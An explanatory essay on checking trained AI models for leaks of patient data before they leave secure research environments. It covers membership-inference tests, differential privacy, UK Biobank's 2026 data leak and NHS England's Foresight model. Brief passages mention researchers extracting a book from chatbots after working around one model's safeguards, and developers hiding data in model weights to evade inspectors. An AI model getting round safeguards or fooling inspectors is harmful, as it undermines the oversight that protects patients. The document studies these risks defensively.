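A checker also has to understand what the numbers mean. If a result describes six patients aged 80 to 89, the checker can apply a minimum group size of ten. The checker can't apply that rule to a single weight in a model, because a weight doesn't describe any particular group of patients.

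Finally, checkers assume that researchers are honest. Ritchie says that output checking covers mistakes and not deliberate deception, which it probably couldn't detect, and that data holders have to keep dishonest people from getting access. For example, a researcher could encode a patient's date of birth and diagnosis in the last few digits of fifty regression estimates, and the results would pass every test described above.

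This assumption is reasonable for most academics, who have little use for a stranger's medical records and could lose their careers by misusing them. It isn't always safe. Accredited users of UK Biobank misused data they had obtained legitimately, although Biobank had no full output check for them to evade. The assumption would be much less safe for an AI developer trying to get a forbidden dataset past an inspector.

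## How trained models are tested before they leave

Suppose the stroke researcher has trained her model on brain scans and wants to give it to a hospital, so she asks to export a file of several million weights. The checkers can't review the file the way they would review a table, because each scan slightly changed almost every weight.

The model file can still reveal whose scans it was trained on. Training rewards a model for being right about its training examples, and a model with enough weights can do this partly by memorising quirks of individual scans instead of learning what strokes look like. It then tends to be more confident about patients it trained on than about new ones, and anyone with a copy can look for that difference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a finished model can disclose its training data even if special hardware hid the data from everyone during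 training.

A British project called GRAIMATTER worked out how secure environments should handle requests to take trained models out. Its report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), draws on interviews with 14 British and six foreign environments, none of which had a mature way of checking models. The team found no published case of a trained model causing a real data breach, and wanted rules in place before one occurred. It also warned that a dishonest researcher could hide records in a model's weights.

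### Checks on the kind of model

Some models contain patient records outright. A nearest-neighbour model predicts whether a new patient will survive by finding the most similar past patients and looking up what happened to them, so the file has to include those patients' records. In an example from DARE UK, researchers ask to release such a model and the checkers block its release. Support vector machines, another common type, keep some of the records for much the same reason. The project considered such models generally unsuitable for release unless the researcher uses a modified, less accurate version.

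Decision trees are more like ordinary tables. A tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 70 and whether they smoke, until each patient lands in a small group. A group of one is as revealing as a table cell with a 1 in it, and a widely used software package allows groups of one by default. Many models combine many trees, and someone may be able to isolate a patient by comparing groups from different trees, much as a reader can isolate a person by subtracting one table from another when each table is safe on its own.

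Smith and colleagues built SACRO-ML, the companion to the acro tool, to catch risky settings before training starts. It warns researchers if a setting is likely to expose someone, and keeps the data holder's limits in a file that researchers can't edit. An early warning can save a lot of computing on a model that would have failed testing.

GRAIMATTER recommended that when a researcher asks to export a model, staff read the training code, check the file type, and confirm that the model is much smaller than its training data, since otherwise it might contain the entire dataset. Staff should also run the model on records they never gave the researcher, to see whether it performs as claimed. These checks mostly catch gross errors. They would also have been of limited use to the stroke researcher, because GRAIMATTER left medical images for later work.

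### Testing whether a patient was in the training data

A membership inference test uses a model to estimate whether a given record was in its training data. It matters most when a record's presence in the data would reveal something private. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who could show that a politician's record was in the training data would learn that the politician had cancer.

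SACRO-ML includes a strong version of the test called LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. For one patient's scan, it works roughly like this:

1. Train many models similar to the researcher's, some with the scan in their training data and some without it.
2. Record how confident each model is in the right answer for that scan.
3. Work out whether the real model's confidence looks more like that of the models that had seen the scan or that of the models that hadn't.
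4. Flag the scan as a member if the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose staff test 10,000 scans that the researcher used for training and 10,000 that she never received, with these invented results:

| | Scans tested | Flagged as members | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Not in the training data | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

On average, the test is barely better than chance, classifying 10,190 of the 20,000 scans (51%) correctly. But it is 20 times as likely to flag a scan that was in the training data as one that wasn't, so a flag multiplies the odds that the scan was in the training data by 20. If an attacker initially put the probability at 50%, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 20:1, which is a probability of 95%. If the attacker started at 1%, a flag raises the probability to only about 17%.

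An average score would therefore hide 200 patients whose presence in the data is much easier to detect. Both DARE UK and Smith and colleagues warn against relying on averages because the exposed patients are often the unusual ones, which is also why checkers look at every cell of a table.

An attacker needs most of a patient's record to run the test, so they may learn little from it. Someone who has a neighbour's brain scan, for example, probably already knows that the neighbour had a stroke. GRAIMATTER accepted this point and said staff should consider whether an attacker could realistically have the necessary information. Politicians and celebrities are at more risk because so much about their health is public. Sharing a model also gives many more people the chance to try the attack, including people who will later get hold of other leaked data.

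### Guessing a missing detail

In attribute inference, an attacker who has part of a person's record uses the model to infer missing details. In another of GRAIMATTER's examples, the attacker knows that a member of parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker tries different values for the missing details, watches how the model responds, and concludes that the MP is probably overweight and has slightly high blood pressure.

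Any useful medical model allows some guesses like this about everyone, because these conditions tend to occur together. SACRO-ML therefore compares how often the attack works on patients in the training data with how often it works on other patients. If the attack fills in blood pressure correctly for 12% of the training patients and 4% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the model is probably leaking. If the rate is 12% for both groups, the attacker has learned only general medical patterns. For numbers, the tool counts a guess as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, a margin that Smith and colleagues took from the rules for withholding cells in tables.

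### What the reviewer receives

When the researcher requests release, SACRO-ML saves the model and writes a report for the checkers. The report shows any settings outside the data holder's limits, whether she changed a setting without retraining the model, and the results of the simulated attacks. In one deliberately unfair attack, the tool trains a second model to recognise whose records were in the training data, using the true list of those people. No outsider would have that list, so it is reassuring if even this attack fails.

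To decide whether the model may leave, staff compare the scores in the report with a threshold that the data holder agreed when it approved the project. Someone also has to decide which details are sensitive, since a model that exposes patients' heights might be acceptable when one that exposes their HIV status isn't. If the model fails, the researcher changes the settings and retrains it, perhaps several times. GRAIMATTER thought this would take expertise that most environments lack, and suggested a shared pool of specialists whose time researchers would pay for.

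### How much a passed test proves

If an attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may be weak. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, argue that checkers should treat such tests like laboratory measurements, with a known detection limit. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If staff run it on 1,000 training records, they should expect one flag even when the model leaks nothing. Twenty flags, as in the example above, would clearly show a leak. Three might be chance, but the model could still be revealing that two of those patients were in the training data.

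Their remedy is to try each test first on models with known leaks, for example by planting invented records in the training data and seeing how many the test finds. This seems clearly right. They also want the person running the test to be independent of whoever decides whether to release the model.

Changes after release are harder to deal with. An environment can't recall weights once someone else has a copy, so a better attack developed in 2030 will work on a model that passed in 2026. A patient may also withdraw consent after release, and by then the environment may have deleted the training data needed to test whether the model reveals anything about her. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing with stronger assumptions about the attacker than seem necessary today. They concede that this allows for attackers who know more, but perhaps not for attackers with better methods.

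### Large generative models

LiRA requires many similar models for comparison. Training them is practical for a small model of brain scans, but not for one that took months to train on thousands of chips. Checkers need other evidence for large generative models, such as chatbots or models that predict a patient's future diagnoses. A useful starting point is how much such a model can store.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much language models can memorise by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be predicted from memory. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion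 parameters.

Whether 3.6 gigabytes is a lot depends on the training data. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on around 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), perhaps 60 terabytes of text. The model can't have memorised even a ten-thousandth of that. But a hospital with 50,000 patients and 20 kilobytes of notes on each has only one gigabyte of text. A model of the same size that trained further on those notes could in principle memorise all of them, although its earlier training would already have used some of its capacity. Secure environments tend to hold datasets that are small compared with large models, so the estimate is less reassuring for them than for companies that train on the internet.

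The size check that GRAIMATTER recommended also does not work here. An 8-billion-parameter model usually takes up about 16 gigabytes on disk, so it is far bigger than the notes whether or not it contains them.

The estimate limits the total but doesn't show which records a model keeps. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how easily several models could continue passages from books. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. The likely reason is that text from Harry Potter appears all over the internet, and repetition makes memorising more likely. Most patients' records appear only once in a dataset, but hospital letters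 often copy the same paragraph about a patient from one visit to the next.

For dangerous data the estimate is no comfort at all, because a list of dangerous mutations might take up only a few kilobytes.

Membership tests do badly on large models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA, a membership test that takes a lot of computation, on language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, it ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its decisions about individual texts were no more stable than a coin flip because they changed with the random choices made during training.

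This is somewhat reassuring for the people in the data, but it makes such tests a poor way to catch a developer training on forbidden data. Even a test as good as the one in the table misses 98% of members, so its failure to flag a particular record is almost no evidence that the record wasn't used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls for tests with fewer misses. It adds that membership is hard to define, because a developer might never have used a certain document but have trained on three web pages that quote it.

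A whole dataset is easier to detect than a single record. If a developer trained on a forbidden file of 10,000 entries, the test in the table would flag about 200 of them instead of the 10 expected by chance. To measure the chance rate, an inspector would need similar entries that the developer was known not to have used. The developer could also make detection harder by rewriting the file before training. A data holder could make it easier by planting unique invented entries, known as canaries, in the file beforehand and later testing whether a model was trained on them.

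Models trained on health records need their own tests, because a correct guess about a patient may come from general medical patterns rather than a memorized record. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) developed such tests in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* for models that generate a patient's future diagnoses and test results. They gave a publicly available model increasing amounts of a patient's real history and checked whether it produced sensitive details that it couldn't have worked out from similar patients. The model leaked more as they supplied more of the history. Such a leak isn't much of a threat if an attacker needs a dozen dated laboratory results to extract one more diagnosis, but it would be if an age and a rare disease were enough. This kind of test would suit Foresight, a generative model that researchers trained on English patients'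 records inside a secure environment.

### Differential privacy

All these tests look for leaks after training. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one record can change the result. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one of its records. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

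and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The symbol ε sets the main limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1, one patient's participation can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 2 it can make an outcome up to 7.4 times as likely.

The formula also limits how well any membership test can work. If ε is 2 and a test flags 0.1% of non-members, it can flag at most 7.4 times that percentage of members, or 0.74% (ignoring δ). The test in the table flagged 2% of members, which would be impossible for such a model. Checkers who saw that result would know that either ε was at least about 3, since e³ is about 20, or the software had a fault. Researchers look for faulty implementations this way.

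Differentially private training usually limits how much each example can change the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to mask even the largest allowed change. The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the finished weights, unlimited computing power and everyone else's records. The ten-person minimum for table cells doesn't protect a person from someone who knows about the other nine.

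The noise makes models worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B. The gap was smaller on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where VaultGemma scored 68% and Gemma 3 1B scored 74%. Google judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. When Google prompted VaultGemma with passages from its training data, it found no sign that the model could continue them word for word.

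Performance fell most on the quiz, probably because the answer to an obscure question may appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy prevents a model from relying on so few. A model for common strokes might therefore lose little of its value, while one for a rare disease could lose most of it.

A low ε can also mislead. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. If the stroke researcher's guarantee covers one scan with ε = 2 and a patient has ten scans in the data, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 20. The permitted factor is then about 485 million, which is no protection. GRAIMATTER found that adding enough noise for acceptable privacy typically makes a model too inaccurate, but still recommended differential privacy, or training on grouped data, for models big enough to memorise records.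 According to Brännvall and colleagues, no data protection authority seems to have said how low ε should be.

Differential privacy also does little to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. It hides what any one record adds but lets the model learn what many records have in common. If a thousand laboratory measurements together show how a virus escapes immunity, a model trained on them could satisfy the formula, pass every privacy test described above, and still learn how the virus does this.

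### Which models may leave

The European health data regulation allows only non-personal data to leave a secure processing environment, so whether a trained model may leave depends on whether it counts as personal data. In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights (EDPB, 2024). A model is therefore not anonymous just because it consists only of numbers, and regulators have to judge each model separately. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

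The standard for other models is strict. Brännvall and colleagues summarise it as an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about any person in the training data, either directly or through queries. The opinion accepts testing as evidence only of resistance to the attacks the testers tried.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) describe a way to judge whether a guess about a person comes from that person's data. The assessor compares results produced with and without the person's records. For example, if a model predicts that a 70-year-old smoker is at risk of a stroke only when her records were included, it is drawing on her data, but if it makes the same prediction without them, it is drawing on knowledge about people in general. LiRA and the formula for differential privacy use essentially the same comparison, so the legal and technical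 tests at least check for the same thing. The draft doesn't specify how reliable a test has to be. The EDPB took comments on it until the end of October.

Meanwhile, environments have made their own rules. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running studies of British volunteers, lets researchers bring AI models in but never lets a model out, whatever its type or purpose. It last changed this policy in December 2025. A ban takes little work to run and doesn't rely on a test that could miss a risky model. But it also blocks harmless models. A simple regression that predicts strokes from five measurements has only a handful of weights, and checkers release results like that every week in ordinary papers. Other scientists also can't reproduce a study properly without the model, as *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) stresses.

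The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) decides case by case whether to release a trained model. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models*, researchers describe their plans in a form at the start of the project. Before release, a specialist attacks the model with full access to its weights and writes a report with numerical risk scores. Staff base their decision on the worst case, and HIC reserves the right to refuse. HIC also wants evidence that any model brought in was trained only on data that HIC may legally host. Few users of a large commercial model could provide that evidence.

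Findata, Finland's authority for reusing health data, relies more on paperwork. According to Brännvall and colleagues, applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model and what they will do with it, and only one of its many questions covers attack tests. That may be enough for a small regression model, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a large generative model, because documents about training don't measure what the model has memorized.

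In a 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set a rule for generative models trained on its restricted-access human genomic data. Researchers were not to share the models or their parameters outside the approved project, or keep them after the project ended. The rule resembles UK LLC's ban but is weaker in practice. UK LLC can stop a file at the airlock, but many NIH-approved researchers have downloaded the data to their own institutions' computers, so the NIH mostly has to trust them to comply.

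The Dundee approach seems best for small models, where strong tests are feasible and sharing has real benefits. For large generative models trained on sensitive records, UK LLC's ban is easier to defend, at least until someone shows that the tests can find leaks in models of that size. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*, also found it unclear who would be legally responsible if an exported model later exposed a patient's information, which is another reason for caution.

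### Keeping the model inside

An environment could avoid most of these problems by never releasing the weights. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues, in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, wrote for Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers access to data on dementia. They identify three reasons why researchers want to export a model, and argue that none of them strictly requires it:

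- To let other scientists check the work, the environment can keep the model and let them apply to use it there, as they would for data.
- To train the model on another hospital's records, the two environments can connect securely, so that neither has to hand over its data.
- To use the model in a clinic, the environment can host it and return only predictions.

The public may prefer AI to be trained inside secure environments. At a workshop that Hotchkiss and colleagues held, 82% of participants were happy for their data to train AI inside a secure environment, and only 12% were happy for it to do so outside one. But the group was small and had just heard talks by people who run such environments.

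Connecting two environments creates a risk of leaks between them. In the usual method, called federated learning, they send each other updated weights after every round of training. Brännvall and colleagues note that this amounts to releasing weights repeatedly, so each environment's operators still have to consider what the other side could extract from the weights.

Hosting is more promising because the host can check who is using the model, limit the number of questions, and give only a yes or no instead of a precise probability. If someone discovers a new attack, the host can change the model or switch it off. GRAIMATTER pointed out that hosting may even allow better medical care, because a model that nobody can copy may not need noise that reduces its accuracy. But the environment then has to keep a clinical service running for years, and any failure will affect the hospitals that rely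 on it.

A hosted model can leak training data through its answers, even if users never get its weights. An attacker can spread questions over many accounts, and some tests of whether a person's record was in the training data need only a yes-or-no answer. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover the first Harry Potter book from four commercial chatbots without access to their weights. The researchers recovered most of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 by asking for continuations. They recovered almost all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after working around its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1. Whether hosting protects patients therefore depends heavily on what the host lets users ask. A service that accepts a scan and returns "stroke" or "no stroke" reveals much less than a chatbot that will discuss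 anything.

Hazardous data need a different filter. If a hosted model has learned how a virus escapes immunity, a single correct answer could be dangerous, so a limit of ten questions a day wouldn't help much. Even if the weights stay inside the secure environment, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, someone would still have to screen the answers for biological danger.

The most restrictive option is to release only findings. The stroke researcher could report that her model spotted 91% of strokes, show how its accuracy varied with patients' age, and describe which features of a scan mattered most. Checkers could apply the rules they already use for tables and graphs. Doctors would learn that such a model is possible, but a hospital that wanted one would have to train its own.

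## What went wrong at UK Biobank and in the Foresight project

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping website offered health records from UK Biobank, a British research store with data on half a million volunteers. Ten months earlier, NHS England had paused work on Foresight, an AI model trained on the records of about 57 million people, after family doctors' representatives questioned whether anyone had permission to use those records for AI. UK Biobank's records leaked through a gap in its controls. Nobody has reported a leak from Foresight, where the dispute is about what the records could be used for.

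Most of what is known about the first case comes from UK Biobank's own account of its failure, a report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). An Oversight Committee of its board wrote the report with help from an independent risk expert. The committee's external members included a former government adviser on national security. The report is frank in places, but the committee's chair also runs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was UK Biobank's chief lawyer, who was one of the executives the committee interviewed.

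### Twelve years of downloads

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened to researchers in 2012. Approved researchers downloaded de-identified records to their own computers. Their institutions signed contracts promising to keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

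UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes. In its version, "safe settings" meant that the contract contained strict security requirements, and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed the researchers' publications. Nobody at UK Biobank controlled the computers that held the data or saw the files that left them. This is a good example of why Green and Ritchie call the phrase "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

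The committee says the technology behind today's secure environments wasn't available in 2012, which may be true of cloud platforms that can serve tens of thousands of people worldwide. But statistical offices had already been running smaller secure environments for years, so UK Biobank was choosing wide access over control, as many health data stores did.

The complete genomes of 500,000 people take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), too much to download. In 2021 UK Biobank therefore opened its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system where researchers could work on the genomes without downloading them, though they could still download most other records. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform compulsory for nearly everything, and that August its contractor went through thousands of existing workspaces and marked every file UK Biobank had supplied as non-downloadable.

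### How altered copies got out

The block didn't apply to files that researchers made themselves, because they needed to download their results to publish them. If a researcher opened a table of volunteers' diagnoses, deleted a column and saved it under a new name, the platform would treat the new file as a result and let her download it. UK Biobank's rules forbade this, and its compulsory training covered researchers' obligations, but no person or program checked the files before they left the platform. The committee believes that the people behind all three sale listings took the data out this way.

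UK Biobank already knew that its platform had no output check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until one was in place, but it continued to offer the diagnoses and other health records already there.

UK Biobank said it did not check files by hand because doing so would take 80 or more full-time staff. That estimate is roughly consistent with experience elsewhere. Figures from the Office for National Statistics suggest that 2,500 requests a year need one and a half to three checkers. At that rate, 80 checkers could handle roughly 65,000 to 130,000 requests a year, or two to five for each of the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform. The estimate is also a fair measure of the staff time UK Biobank saved by letting files leave unchecked.

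### Tracing the sellers

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Some mentioned other health databases, including Finland's FinnGen and the American All of Us programme, and UK Biobank warned those organisations. UK Biobank judged that three listings offered records of individual volunteers.

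The first listing advertised tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, with coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer and used screenshots from the seller to identify a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The researcher in charge there said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale.

UK Biobank traced another listing to Tongji Hospital in much the same way. A firm working for UK Biobank obtained a sample from the seller, and staff matched the sample to the hospital's project. The researcher in charge blamed a temporary employee who, as in the earlier case, was unregistered and had used a registered researcher's account.

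The remaining listing included a screenshot with codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital investigated and said that the dataset on sale wasn't the one it had received. UK Biobank obtained a copy and agreed, because the records matched a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's codes ended up in an advertisement for the Shanghai project's data.

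UK Biobank replaces volunteers' names with codes, which evidently differ enough between projects for a screenshot to show which project a file came from. This works a little like planting invented entries in a dataset. However, the codes don't identify the person who copied the data, and a careful seller could replace the codes. Another anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese training company, of using volunteers' records without permission and supplied a sample. UK Biobank couldn't conclusively match the sample to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to Soochow University.

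UK Biobank now requires a code as a second check at login, but a researcher can still share the code with someone else. Its contract is with the institution, so UK Biobank had never itself vetted the people who reportedly exported the data. UK Biobank banned four hospitals from further access, including the two involved in the confusing Beijing listing. The bans give hospitals a reason to watch their staff, but they also punish honest researchers who work there.

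### What the committee could not establish

A contractor searched the internet and the dark web for UK Biobank's data, and the company that ran the platform flagged unusual downloads after they happened. Neither form of monitoring alerted UK Biobank to the listings, and the independent risk expert concluded that it might never have known about them without the tip-off. The three known sellers were found by chance on one website, and there is no good way to estimate how many others there were.

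The explanations for the leaks are also weakly supported. They come largely from the hospitals, which had an obvious interest in blaming an unregistered junior, and the committee says UK Biobank had little opportunity to check them. The committee doesn't know who the sellers were working for or why they did it. The platform's logs go back to mid-2024 and might help answer some of these questions, but in June UK Biobank had only begun to review them, and the committee warned that they might be incomplete.

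Even the way the data got out is less certain than the committee's summary suggests. The Second Xiangya project had been running for years and had downloaded records before the 2024 block, so it already had an older copy. UK Biobank believes that the seller exported the data from the platform, but the report doesn't give evidence to rule out the older copy as the source.

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, complains that the committee published no analysis of how many users had used the download function, or for which data. This seems a fair criticism. A count of large exported tables with one row per volunteer would show much better than a search of Xianyu whether the three cases were exceptional.

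The committee repeatedly says that nobody is believed to have bought the data. Alibaba removed the listings quickly, and there is no evidence of a completed sale to a real customer. But UK Biobank's contractor obtained volunteers' records from one of the sellers, so at least one seller could supply them. A file that has been listed for sale once can also be listed again under another name.

UK Biobank was slow to tell its full board and its volunteers. The full board heard a week after the tip, and many volunteers learned from the news because UK Biobank sent its first emails to them on 28 April, five days after a minister's statement in Parliament. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led 166 to withdraw.

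### Copies already in circulation

Closing the platform did nothing about the copies that researchers had downloaded before 2024. UK Biobank lists them roughly as follows:

- About 1,500 institutions had permission to download records before the platform became compulsory.
- About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended haven't confirmed that they deleted their copies.
- About 200 institutions hold exemptions that let them keep working on downloaded records, typically until the end of 2026.
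- An unknown number may have taken records from the platform despite the rules.

In April 2026, some 1,200 projects were still entitled to their downloads, and the last of these entitlements runs until April 2027. The contracts allow UK Biobank to audit deletions, and the committee wants it to start doing so, beginning with the riskiest cases. An auditor can confirm that a file is no longer on the computers they check, but not that nobody made another copy.

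Some of these downloads had already leaked by accident. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and most researchers post it on GitHub. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder can easily include the data file stored with the code. Anyone can then copy the file until UK Biobank notices and has it removed.

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that this kind of exposure had happened repeatedly, according to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said there had been hundreds of public leaks in the past year, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. Most of these researchers probably meant no harm, but a careless upload can spread a file more widely than selling it to one customer.

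How much this matters depends on whether someone can identify a volunteer from a file without names. Rocher says the Guardian showed that two facts about a person can be enough. UK Biobank replies that it knows of no volunteer in 14 years who was identified without actively cooperating, and that the Guardian's volunteer had cooperated.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. The volunteer's cooperation made the test ethical, but an ex-husband or an employer might already know the same two facts, and UK Biobank would be unlikely to hear about it if someone quietly looked up a former partner. UK Biobank does remove more than names. It leaves out rare occupations and the names of hospitals, blurs faces in brain scans, and gives locations only to the nearest kilometre, or the nearest ten in thinly populated areas. These steps protect most volunteers from a stranger with no particular target, but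 they do much less to protect a volunteer with a rare disease from somebody who knows them.

The committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and wants outside research that takes into account recent AI models and what volunteers post on social media. A person might need days to compare thousands of records with public posts, but a capable AI model could do much of that work for little money.

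### Models trained on the volunteers' records

The committee also warns of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model that researchers have trained on individual records into reproducing those records. It gives no example, and the tests described earlier suggest that the risk varies greatly with the kind of model. The committee says that UK Biobank was already looking at the problem and needs to do so faster.

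The old downloads make it much harder to trace models trained on the data. A researcher who trained a model on the platform will have left some trace in its logs, but one who used a university computer in 2019 may have left none that UK Biobank can see. Even if all 1,500 institutions deleted the data they downloaded, the models would remain, and UK Biobank would have no complete list of them. Its contracts require researchers to report on their projects each year and return their results, which should reveal some models, but it relies on the researchers to comply.

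If a regulator asked UK Biobank to certify that a company's medical AI had never trained on its volunteers' data, UK Biobank could say whether it had ever approved the company, but not whether the company had bought a file from a student or found one on GitHub. The operator of a secure environment can account for all training on the environment's data only if no usable copies exist outside it.

### The new output check

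UK Biobank first planned to put a strict limit on the size of exported files and to check exports daily for suspicious behaviour, according to Digital Health News' *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

A size limit alone would have been a poor filter, because a limit low enough to stop the theft would also block the results of large genetic studies. A plain table with ten short facts about each of 500,000 people takes up perhaps 20 megabytes. A genetic study that tests ten million points in the genome produces a results file with ten million rows, which is many times larger and may be safe to publish.

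At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform completely on 23 April and cut off analyses that were still running. It told researchers to expect access again in early May. The committee later called this unrealistic and said the platform would stay closed until there was an output check. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and funding at risk.

The permanent system combines an airlock with what UK Biobank calls a decision engine, software that uses AI to judge whether a file contains records of individual volunteers, so that staff need to look at fewer files. UK Biobank was choosing suppliers for both in the first half of 2026. In April it promised automated checks around the end of the year, but the detailed timetable in the June report gives a later date for the decision engine, between April and June 2027.

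A check of either kind would make stealing half a million records much harder, so it is well worth running. But the committee goes too far in claiming that, once one is running, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". A check should catch a table that somebody has renamed or slightly altered, which is apparently all the sellers had to do, but a determined thief could split the table into many small files. Output checking isn't designed to catch deliberate deception.

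The committee's report doesn't mention any plan to test the software by trying to smuggle known records past it.

*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), an announcement by UK Biobank's chief executive, set out a plan to reopen the platform in stages from September. At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not take anything out. Exports would resume later in the year with a manual check of limited capacity, and the automated check would follow by early 2027. Only institutions that had completed their training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects would regain access. In mid-September, researchers were still asking under the announcement when they could return.

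The condition about deletion may be the most useful part of the plan. An institution that has ignored years of reminders about an old contract has a strong reason to reply if its current projects depend on replying. But the condition gives UK Biobank no leverage over institutions that have finished with its data for good, and any institution could just as easily send a false confirmation.

### How Foresight worked

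Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight in NHS England's secure environment, where staff check results before they are released. The model stayed inside that environment, which was the kind UK Biobank was still trying to build.

To train the model, the researchers turn each diagnosis, operation and prescription into one of about 40,000 codes and put each patient's codes in chronological order. The model then learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a sentence. For example, it could use the medical history of a man with diabetes and high blood pressure to estimate his chance of a stroke, or of any other event that has a code. The developers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), mention an earlier version trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital.

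The national version was far bigger. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and more than 10 billion medical events between November 2018 and December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The figures may come from different versions of the dataset, but the gap of six million people is a little awkward because the project's main dispute is over whose records it used and why.

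To train the model, the team set up the first cluster of graphics processors inside NHS England's environment, with support from Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks. NHS England says that neither company could see the records or the model. The records and the model were to stay inside the environment, and NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre linked to the project, described both as under strict NHS control.

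The developers had a reasonable case for working at this scale. Smaller datasets contain few people with any given rare disease and can under-represent minorities, so a model trained on one hospital's patients may perform poorly for both groups. The developers also showed that an environment built for statistics could be used to train a fairly large generative model, which had been an open question.

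### The dispute over permission

The researchers got access through a consortium that the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre brought together to study Covid-19 and its effects on health. They stated in a footnote to their slides that the data were available only for Covid-related research. NHS England described the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic".

The developers announced Foresight in May 2025. Within a month, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represents family doctors on computing matters, objected that nobody had told it about this use of the records. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator.

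Family doctors have a formal say because they are data controllers, legally responsible for what happens to their patients' records. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, wanted to be sure that nobody was using patient data "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme" (RCGP, 2025). David Wrigley of the British Medical Association said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the right process (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). Neither claimed that any patient's record had leaked.

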